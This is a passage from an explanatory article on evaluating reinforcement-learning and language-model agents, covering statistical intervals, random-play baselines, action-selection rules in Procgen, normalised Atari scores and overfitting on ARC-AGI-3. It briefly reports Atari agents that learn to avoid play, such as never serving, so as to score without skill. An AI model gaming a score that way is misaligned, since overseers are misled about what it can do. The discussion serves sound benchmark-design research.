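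A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so its width shrinks towards zero as you add runs. Someone who will train only one agent may care more about the range of likely outcomes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a *tolerance interval* for this, for instance a range that contains 90% of all runs with 95% confidence. Its width doesn't shrink to zero, because the runs themselves differ.

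### Averages over many games

Researchers usually want one number for all the games in a benchmark such as Procgen, so they first rescale each game's scores to a common range. The mean of the rescaled scores can still depend heavily on one or two games with extreme scores. The median ignores most of the data, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing scores with the interquartile mean. For example, five runs on each of 16 games give 80 scores. The researcher discards the lowest 20 and the highest 20 and averages the other 40. The result is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and less noisy than the median. On the 26 Atari games, the median needed 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty was acceptably small.

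They calculate an interval with the *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, a computer draws five runs at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing separately within each game, which is what "stratified" means here, keeps every game equally represented. In their tests, the method worked well from about 10 runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. The method also treats the test levels as fixed, so a researcher who has only a few levels should resample those as well.

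When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published Procgen results with 10 runs per game, many claimed improvements looked doubtful. The method UCB-DrAC had been reported to improve on another, PLR, but on a randomly chosen game, a run of UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating a run of PLR. For several other claimed improvements, the chance that the supposedly better method would win was between 50% and 70%.

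The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for held-out tests because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. If an agent learns nothing useful for new levels in four of 16 games, those games may make up the entire bottom quarter, and the summary will not reflect the failure. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar objection for single tasks. In its experiments, some DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode, and an average that excludes them hides a fault of the algorithm. The paper considers the interquartile mean most useful across games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. Even then, it makes sense to publish each game's score alongside it.

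Comparing many methods also makes a false positive more likely. With five comparisons against a baseline, the simplest correction is to allow each a 1% error rate instead of 5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests applying this correction to bootstrap intervals too, or using a less strict method that limits the expected share of false positives among the differences found.

### When designers fit the algorithm to the benchmark

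A developer can follow all of these steps and still end up with an algorithm that works in only one game. Whiteson and colleagues warned about this kind of tuning to a familiar benchmark, in which designers gradually build what they learn about the game into the algorithm. Held-out levels from the same game don't reveal the problem, because that knowledge applies to them too.

Whether it is a fault to tailor an algorithm to particular environments depends on its intended use. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting an algorithm to the environments it is meant for, which is always desirable, from fitting it to the test at the expense of those environments. An algorithm designed only for mazes is fine if people will use it only for mazes. If its designer presents it as a general method, the test has to hold out whole games.

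Whiteson and colleagues propose testing agents on varied environments. In one example, an agent has to hover a helicopter in wind of unknown speed, so the designer can't build in the right response to any particular wind. In the open version of this scheme, designers know the distribution of environments and can practise on as many samples as they like. In the secret version, they get only a fixed set of samples, which also protects against tuning to a distribution that only approximates the real one. The secret version needs a trusted outsider to run the test, so Whiteson and colleagues expect it to be practical mainly for competitions.

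*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), a paper on teams of agents that learn together, raises the concern that the field may already have overfitted to SMAC, a popular set of StarCraft battles, because paper after paper uses the same maps. It offers signs of overfitting but doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require new maps that nobody had tuned on.

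### When one known game is the whole task

Much of this is arguably unnecessary if a policy only ever has to play one particular level of *Sonic*, because there is no gap between training and test performance to measure, and memorising the level is a perfectly good solution.

A score can matter in itself when the test is the real problem, as Whiteson and colleagues accept. They add that such a task may not require learning, because a planning algorithm could work out what to do if the environment is fully known. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also makes an exception for developers whose only goal is to solve a simulation. They can tune as much as they like, but should count the tuning as part of the method and include it in the method's total computation.

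If the game has chance events, a checkpoint chosen for its high score needs to be tested again on the same level with new random events. In a two-player game such as chess, which always starts from the same position, a policy that beats the opponents it trained against may lose to others, so the tester has to hold out opponents instead of levels.

The objection no longer applies if the game changes or if someone uses the score to support a broader claim, such as that the algorithm can learn platform games. If an update moves one platform, the old score doesn't show whether the policy can still finish the level.

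## What comparison with random play reveals

Even with a correctly set up held-out test, a tester who doesn't know how well random play does on the same levels can misread the generalisation gap. Keshari gives an example from Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent searches a maze for coloured keys, opens the matching locks and earns 10 points for reaching a gem. After 25 million training steps, agents with one network design had a gap 1.06 points smaller than agents with another, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But neither design clearly beat random play on held-out levels, so there was hardly any generalisation to compare, and the smaller gap doesn't show that the first design generalises better.

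### Eight games and their random floors

Keshari trained agents on eight Procgen games with PPO, the standard actor-critic algorithm, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. There were six runs per game across two network designs.

Each policy then played 128 episodes on each of three random draws from its training levels and each of three draws from 100 held-out levels. An agent choosing randomly among Procgen's 15 actions played on the same draws. The choice of draw can change a result. When Keshari compared the two designs' held-out scores in Heist on one draw at a time, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

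The table shows average scores on held-out levels after 8 million steps. Each trained policy played once by sampling actions from its probabilities and once by choosing actions greedily.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
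| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, the agents clearly beat random play in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. In BigFish and BossFight, all six runs scored above random play, but the two network designs differed so much that the average was inconclusive. In Heist, the difference from random play was −0.27 points, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to +0.31, so the agents may be slightly better or slightly worse than random play. A separate test could not establish that the two are practically equal.

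Subtracting the floor from a policy's score avoids a problem with ratios, which can be very large just because the floor is close to zero. The sampled Miner policy scores five times its floor, but BossFight's score is fifteen times its floor even though the result there is inconclusive. In FruitBot the floor is negative, so the ratio means nothing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, describes the same problem with Freeway. Random play scores almost nothing in that game, so dividing by its score turned ordinary results of 10 to 20 points into thousands.

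### The action rule

In Miner, the agent digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. The sampled policy scored 5.93, but the greedy version of the same networks scored 0.60 and did worse than random play in all six runs. Someone who tested only greedy play would conclude that training had made the agents worse than chance.

Greedy play was also much worse in Heist. Each level is worth either 10 points or nothing, so the scores translate directly into success rates. The agent solved about 29% of held-out levels with sampled actions and 5% with greedy actions, while random play solved 32%. In FruitBot, however, greedy play scored higher than sampled play in all six runs, so no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

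Sampling from a PPO agent's action probabilities tests the policy that PPO trained. Always taking the most probable action tests a different policy, unless one action nearly always has most of the probability. Algorithms such as DQN learn the value of each action, and their trained policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value. Testers should select actions by the rule the agent will follow when deployed, and state that rule.

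The generalisation gap also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or chooses them greedily. In Heist, the gap after 8 million steps was 1.54 points with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The greedy gap was smaller only because greedy play scored below the floor on both the training levels and the new ones.

A policy's *entropy*, the spread of its action probabilities, can also mislead developers who use it to judge whether training has settled on a way to play. The Miner policy's entropy was 77% of the maximum, which might suggest almost random play, yet its sampled actions scored far above the floor. Much of the spread was between buttons that do the same thing. Miner has only five distinct actions among its 15 buttons, and across the eight games such duplicates accounted for between 32% and 66% of the entropy.

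Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which action rule other researchers use. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. Nine of the eleven don't set the rule explicitly where the test runs, so the researchers never had to decide which policy they were measuring. Three of these inherit the rule from a default setting, and six reuse the code that samples actions during training. Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong, and using the same rule on both sets of levels is a fair comparison.

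### How a trained policy falls below random play

A greedy policy can do worse than chance by repeating a mistake that random play would soon undo, like the maze agent in Ghosh's example of acting under uncertainty, which keeps walking into the same wall. Even a very slight preference is enough. If the agent gives a probability of 52% to walking into the wall and 48% to the step that leads out, greedy play never gets out. With sampled actions, the agent gets past the wall within ten steps with a probability of

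1 − 0.52¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

In *Rogue-Gym* (2019), a study of agents in generated dungeons, one agent played a fairly easy new dungeon after training on only 10 levels. It assigned an 85% probability to moving left at the start and later got stuck in a passage. It scored 0.6, while an agent trained on 40 levels with an L2 penalty scored 503.9.

A trained policy can also score below random play when actions are chosen greedily, because the probability of one move may be split across several buttons. In Miner, three buttons all move the agent left. Suppose each has a probability of 15% and the only button for moving up has 20%. Moving left has a total probability of 45%, but the greedy choice is up if no other button has more than 20%.

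Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing the most probable move. To find the equivalent buttons, he copied 400 situations per game, tried every button in each copy and compared what happened over five steps. The new rule changed the chosen move on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist. It didn't help, as the scores in Miner (0.47) and Heist (0.08) were still below the floor and the score in CoinRun fell from 3.57 to 2.71.

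Divided support among buttons therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, and repeated mistakes are a more likely explanation. But the check doesn't prove this. The new rule kept buttons separate if they were equivalent only in certain situations. It may also have merged buttons that do different things, because Keshari identified equivalent buttons in situations reached by random play. In StarPilot, where the change should hardly matter, the new rule lowered the average score by 3.2 points, though this could be chance.

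A more direct test would keep the greedy rule but prevent the agent from revisiting situations. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) does this for planning problems by keeping a list of visited situations and choosing the best option that leads to a new one. If the greedy agent's score in Heist rose well above 0.45 with this restriction, that would be good evidence that repetition had been lowering it.

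### How much of the advantage survives

The floor also makes it possible to ask what share of an agent's advantage over random play carries over to new levels. With F_train and F_test as the random floors on the two sets of levels, the *surviving share* is

(Out(π) − F_test) / (In(π) − F_train)

It is 100% if the whole advantage survives, zero if the agent is no better than random play on new levels, and negative if it is worse. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change it. For Heist after 25 million steps, the share is

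(3.00 − 3.15) / (6.94 − 3.54) = −0.15 / 3.40 ≈ −4%

The table compares this with the other two games that Keshari trained for 25 million steps, using sampled actions.

| Game | Generalisation gap | Advantage in training | Advantage on held-out levels | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 2.11 | 28.58 | 26.20 | 92% |
| FruitBot | 5.92 | 29.31 | 23.62 | 81% |
| Heist | 3.94 | 3.40 | −0.15 | −4% |

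FruitBot has the largest gap, but its agents keep most of their advantage over random play on held-out levels, while Heist's agents keep none despite a smaller gap. The −4% figure for Heist is imprecise, since Keshari's 95% interval for the held-out advantage runs from −0.73 to +0.44, which corresponds to a share between about −21% and +13%.

Subtracting the random-play score separately for each set of levels helps correct for one set being easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39 points without any learning. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but it would still count towards the agent's gap of 3.94.

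The surviving share becomes unstable when the training advantage is close to zero. After 25 million steps, greedy play in Heist was 0.01 points above the floor on the training levels, with a score of 3.55, and 2.23 points below it on held-out levels, so the share is about −22,000%. In Miner after 8 million steps, greedy play was below the floor on both sets, by 0.03 and 0.57 points, and the share is about +1,900%. Greedy play in Heist after 8 million steps gives the most misleading result. It was 2.38 points below the floor in training and 2.70 below it on held-out levels, so the share is 113%, which looks like perfect generalisation. The share is meaningful only if the agent clearly beats random play in training, and a tester should report both advantages next to it.

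### Reading the two scores together

In the table below, "at the floor" means that the test found no clear difference from random play.

| Training levels | Held-out levels | Example | What it suggests | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the floor | Above the floor | Miner, sampled | Some of what the agent learned works on new levels | That it plays well or has the intended goal |
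| Above the floor | At the floor | Heist after 25 million steps, sampled | The agent's gains are mostly specific to its training levels | That it memorised them, or that nothing carried over |
| At the floor | At the floor | CoinRun, greedy | The tested policy has not learned the game | That training failed, since sampled actions may do better |
| Any | Below the floor | Miner, greedy | The policy commits to bad choices or repeats them | That the network learned nothing useful |

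A policy with modest skill can be classed as "at the floor" because the test had too few episodes. In Heist, the random floor alone has a standard error of 0.24 points after 384 episodes. Even if the trained policy's score had no error, the test would have less than 80% power to detect an advantage below about 0.7 points, so it would often miss one.

Keshari's study has other limits. The agents scored well below what the standard 25 million steps of training achieve on held-out levels. Longer training usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer actions, which should bring sampled and greedy play closer together, so the large differences may be most relevant to short training runs. The study covers one algorithm and half of the Procgen games, and most conditions had only three runs per network design. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which may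 partly explain their higher scores. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first round of results.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) gives the Heist result some independent support. It calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games to generalise in, and notes that methods had long done only slightly better than a random walk. Progress in Heist is possible, however, since ExpGen scored 7.4 on new levels.

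### Stronger baselines that need little or no skill

Beating random play takes little skill. In the Atari game Centipede, an agent that presses up, right and fire together in every frame can score 12,890, more than DQN (8,390) or a professional human games tester (11,963).

*The Arcade Learning Environment* compared five early learning methods with a baseline that repeats a single action throughout the game. For each game, the researchers tried all 18 actions and used the one that scored highest. The table shows five of the 55 games.

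| Game | Random play | Best constant action | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,804 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| Road Runner | 36 | 900 | 68 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 907 |

The learning agents beat random play by about 24 points in Tennis, but an agent can get about the same margin without skill by avoiding play, since it then loses no points and scores 0. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that agents do learn to avoid play, for instance by never serving.

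The best learning agent scored below random play in only two of the 55 games, but in 15 games it scored below at least one of three baselines: random play, the best constant action, or a constant action replaced by a random one 5% of the time. Several baselines are worth measuring. In Asteroids, for example, holding down a single button scores much worse than random play. On generated levels, the tester should pick the best constant action on the training levels and score it on the held-out ones, because the best of 18 candidates may have scored well by luck.

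A policy trained with the screen hidden is an even stronger baseline. If it also has no memory, it can only learn a fixed probability for each action. Random play and constant actions are special cases of this, so the best such policy scores at least as high as any of them on the levels used to choose it. Cobbe and colleagues use blind policies to define the "trivially achievable" score in each Procgen game.

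Some of Keshari's results look weaker against the blind policy than against random play. In Dodgeball, his agents scored 1.09 on held-out levels, above random play at 0.47 but below the blind policy at 1.5, so their score doesn't show that they benefited from seeing the screen. In CoinRun, they beat random play by 2.44 points but the blind policy by only 0.72. The comparison with the blind policy is approximate because its scores come from different test code and levels.

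A baseline can also use the agent's observations without learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) filled small neural networks with random weights and tested them on five simple control tasks. They drew 10,000 networks of each design and ran each network for 20 episodes. On Cartpole, where random play scores about 20 out of 200, more than 3% of the simplest networks averaged above 195, the threshold for solving the task.

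Random weights can do so much better than random actions because a network reacts to the same situation in the same way each time. The simplest Cartpole network has only eight weights, and presumably a fair number of random settings happen to push the cart towards the side where the pole is falling. If a share p of random networks solves a task, the chance that at least one of N does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

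When 3% of random networks solve Cartpole, trying a hundred gives a 95% chance of finding one that does. Solving Cartpole is therefore very weak evidence that a learning algorithm works well. Other tasks were harder. On Pendulum, where a good score is about −140, the best random network without bias terms reached only −635.

Picking the best of 10,000 networks favours lucky ones, so the chosen network would have to play new levels to serve as a baseline for a generalisation test. Nobody seems to have done this for Procgen. Oller and colleagues left games with image input to future work because random guessing scales badly to large networks, and Keshari lists this baseline as one he didn't measure.

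### What human-normalised Atari scores hide

Atari researchers usually report scores on a scale that already includes random play. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for the *human-normalised score*:

100 · (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

By this measure, holding down one combination of buttons in Centipede is superhuman, since it scores more than the professional tester.

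The human reference is far below the best human play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the level of someone with two hours of practice. When Toromanoff and colleagues put human world records on the same scale, the records' median was 4,400%, while Rainbow's was about 200%. With the world record as 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%. Later agents have come much closer to the records, but their scores still depend heavily on the scale. The agent LBC averages more than 11,000% on the usual scale, and its median is about 65% on the world-record scale.

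The score is also unstable when the human and random scores are close together, just like the surviving share. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists −18.6 for random play and −16.4 for the human in Double Dunk, a basketball game. Each extra point is therefore worth 45 percentage points. An agent that refuses to play scores 0 in that game, which would be

100 · (0 + 18.6) / 2.2 ≈ 845%

Games like this can dominate an average, and a median depends on which games are included. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), adding seven games to a set of 49 lowered the median by 21 percentage points, to 127.5%.

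Researchers rarely measure the random score in the formula themselves. Many copy it from earlier work, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does with figures from 2015, and the published figures disagree. For Private Eye, that paper gives 24.9, *Turning Sand to Gold* gives 662.8 and *The Arcade Learning Environment* gives −754. An agent that scored 300 would beat random play by two of these figures but not by the other. Different starting positions and time limits probably explain much of the disagreement. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in games like Atlantis, where good agents never die, a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one.

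Even with perfect reference scores, a human-normalised score doesn't measure performance on new levels if the agent was scored on the game it trained on. A score of 200% is then still an in-sample score, because normalising only changes the units. Scoring agents on the game they trained on is still common. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, averages the returns from the last tenth of training and has no separate test.

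## When the agent is tuned on a few games and tested on others

A training set can also be a small sample of whole games. Developers of agents built on large language models often want the agents to play games they weren't prepared for, but have only a few games to work with. The developers may improve the harness (the software that handles the model's observations, memory, tools and actions), let the model improve it, or train the model's weights by reinforcement learning. If they do any of these on five games, the in-sample score has a sample size of five, however many levels those games contain, and the out-of-sample score has to come from other games.

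### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 puzzle games designed for this kind of test. Each game shows a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

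The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human took h actions on a level and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human took 10 scores 1% on that level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent completes the first three of six levels, using twice as many actions as the human on each. It scores 25% on each of those levels, so its score for the game is 0.25 · (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 7%, even though it completed half the levels.

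The designers of ARC-AGI-3 kept the score from random play close to zero. They mapped the states a player can reach in each level and required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries. They allowed a higher rate on introductory levels, and random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. If random play solved the first level of a six-level game at that rate and never got further, its average score per try would be at most 1/355 · 1/21, or 0.013%. A score of 30% is therefore strong evidence of skill in ARC-AGI-3, unlike in Heist.

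An agent can solve one level without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, even though it wrongly wrote in its reasoning that a click teleports the character. The level could be solved despite this mistake, so, as in CoinRun, it didn't distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

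### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models on their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 fully private for its annual competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific* overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then tests it on those games. To show that such a score can mean little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The Brute exploits the deterministic Atari emulator in a similar way, except that it searches for the moves itself.

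*Domain-specific* overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer could train a model on many generated imitations of the games, or write strategies for this type of game into the harness. Testing on new ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't detect this overfitting, because the preparation helps on those games too. Similarly, testing on new levels from the same generator doesn't detect overfitting to that generator.

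As with other kinds of tuning to a benchmark, this is a fault only if the developer claims more than skill at these particular games. The foundation objects because it wants to measure the model's general ability, not the human effort that went into its harness, so it keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard.

Before the launch, the foundation had outside researchers build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. The harnesses tended to help either a great deal or hardly at all. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

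The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The BP35 result fits this conclusion, but the score jumped on TR87, which also wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked on. Together, the two results suggest that the harness helps on some new games and not on others. The jump on TR87 also shows that the model could read the grid and send its moves in the required format, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the low scores.

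### Perfect public scores and the private games

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. By the autumn, several teams had reached the maximum score on the public games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists three harnesses, Tycho, VISTA and AVO, that scored 100%. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports 100%, with 44% as many actions as the human players took. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, which scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness.

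The official tests use the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Its score on the official leaderboard was still 99.9% when Lehmann and Vahdati checked on 13 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the results the foundation released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with such an adapter and the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

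| System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho, VISTA, AVO and MEMENTO 3 | 25 public | 100% |
| Schema with Claude Fable 5 | 25 public | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 55 semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | 55 semi-private | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner | 55 fully private | 72.56% |

Going from the public games to the private ones is a deliberate change of source. The private games are designed to be harder, for people as well as for AI, and they use many rules that don't appear in the public ones. Even an untuned agent would probably score lower on them, so it would be a mistake to read the difference between 100% and 62.7% as overfitting.

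The models and harnesses also differ. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on the same private games from a change in how it keeps its reasoning, which is unrelated to the content of any game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The competition winner's score isn't comparable with either model's, since entries must run offline and can't call a commercial model.

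The 99.9% score is good evidence that the strongest models no longer have trouble with unfamiliar games of this type, at least with a suitable general-purpose setup. It provides little evidence about the harnesses that people refined on the public games, because the official leaderboard excludes them and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on the public set. According to ARC Prize's account of the competition's first milestone, one prize-winning competitor said that checks on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, but that is only one person's experience.

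A test in a different domain can help detect the second kind of overfitting. Zeng and colleagues also ran Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. So Schema's design is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, though these results don't show how well it would do on the private ARC-AGI-3 games.

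To separate the effect of tuning from that of difficulty, researchers can run the tuned and untuned harnesses on both sets of games, with the same model, and compare the improvements. If tuning adds 40 points on the public games and 10 on the private ones, the 30-point difference can't simply be due to harder games, because the untuned harness played them too. This test isn't conclusive, since a harness may have less room to improve on harder games, but it is much better than comparing two scores that differ in several ways at once.

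### When a model rewrites its own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati made this comparison for harnesses that models wrote and revised without human help. They split the 25 public games into five development games and 20 held-out ones. Each model wrote a complete harness, used it to play the development games, and then revised the code after receiving the scores, costs and records of play. After a second round of play and revision, Lehmann and Vahdati also tested all three versions on the held-out games, which never influenced the revisions.

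The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent runs of each. That gave 27 *lineages*, each consisting of a first harness and two revisions. Lehmann and Vahdati define the *adaptation gap* as

G = (Dev₂ − Dev₀) − (Test₂ − Test₀)

where Dev and Test are the average scores on the development and held-out games, 0 marks the first harness and 2 the second revision. G is the amount by which the generalisation gap grew during the revisions. Any difference in difficulty that was there from the start cancels out.

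The first harnesses scored about equally on both sets, 26.13 on the development games and 24.54 on the held-out ones. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80. The difference between these gains, the adaptation gap, was 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have helped considerably on new games or not at all. Fifteen lineages improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse.

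Some of the changes were large. In one lineage of GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the held-out games fell from 43.95 to 21.99 after the model replaced long chains of linked calls with separate calls and a limited memory. The cost per game also fell, from $31.39 to $7.18. In another lineage, a revision to the memory and the action limits raised the score from 29.24 to 53.56.

Smaller changes in a single lineage are hard to interpret. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. This noise mostly averages out over 27 lineages.

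The small number of games is a more serious limit. The intervals come from resampling the lineages and treat the 25 games as fixed, so they describe uncertainty about only these games. With only five development games, a single one can change the result a lot. Leaving out one at a time gave gaps between 3.02 and 7.84 points. The gap stayed positive each time, but a different choice of five games might have given a rather different figure.

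Weak agents also lower the average gap. Three of the nine combinations scored close to zero throughout, so they couldn't have much of a gap. Without them, the average gap was 8.52 points (3.16 to 14.11) and the held-out gain was 4.82 (−1.44 to 11.38).

The models could keep an earlier version but never did. Each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried selecting the version with the highest development score among the three in each lineage.

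| Version used | Held-out score | Gain over first version | Lineages better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 24.54 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 27 |
| Second revision | 27.34 | 2.80 | 15 / 12 / 0 |
| Highest development score | 29.06 | 4.53 | 13 / 5 / 9 |
| Highest held-out score | 30.66 | 6.13 | 18 / 0 / 9 |

The rule raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This was about three-quarters of the gain that a perfect choice among the three versions would have achieved. The rule kept the first version in nine lineages, and the number of lineages that got worse fell from twelve to five. When the top scorer is chosen, its development score is inflated by luck, but the score can still be useful for choosing a version.

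This result needs a new test, because Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after seeing the held-out scores. They might have tried a different rule if this one had looked bad. The rule's advantage over always using the second revision is also modest, at 1.72 points (0.38 to 3.67). The chosen harnesses also cost more to run, at $9.15 per game compared with $7.57.

Models can do well in this setup. GPT-6 Astra wrote three harnesses for itself, and their final scores on held-out games were between 92.6 and 97.6. Claude Opus 5 at its extra-high effort setting averaged 39.95 with its own harnesses, but scored 100% at the same setting with Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance. Part of that difference may be overfitting, because Tycho's developers used all 25 public games when choosing between versions. Tycho also lets the model see the full record of play and calls the model far more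 often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human guidance.

### Notes that don't transfer

A revised harness can help in a new game only if the revision contains something that applies there. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with grid puzzles from the first edition of ARC, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples. A model worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules and could keep what it learned. The researchers then froze it and tested it on new puzzles based on the same 25 rules and, separately, on puzzles based on 100 unfamiliar rules. They penalized it for every wrong answer and every example it requested, and measured how much lower its total penalty was than that of a version that remembered nothing.

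With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, storing a program for each rule saved 65% of the cost on familiar rules but only 3% on unfamiliar ones (interval −2% to 9%). There is no reason to expect a program that solves one puzzle to solve another. Notes in the harness also saved little or nothing on unfamiliar rules, even when a stronger model wrote the notes.

Training the small model's weights to imitate the stronger model worked better, with savings of 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones (23% to 35%). But the stronger model had expert guidance, and the reinforcement learning variants that Lenton and colleagues tried failed. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training weights can carry skill to new tasks, but it does not show that reinforcement learning on a few games will do so.

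### Training a language model in one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen2.5, in each of two sizes, for each of five text environments, then tested every copy in all five. The environments were WebShop (shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). During training, the model made eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm made the actions in the better attempts more likely.

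The table shows the scores of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each copy's score in the environment where it trained is in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
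| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, training raised the larger model's score by about 41 points in the environment it was trained in and by 3.44 points in the other four. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32 points. With the untrained model as the baseline instead of random play, about 8% of the larger model's advantage carries over to a new environment.

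When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, so the copies did not simply memorise their training tasks. The model generalised well to other tasks in the same environment but mostly poorly to other environments. Both can be true because a copy can train on thousands of tasks that all come from one environment.

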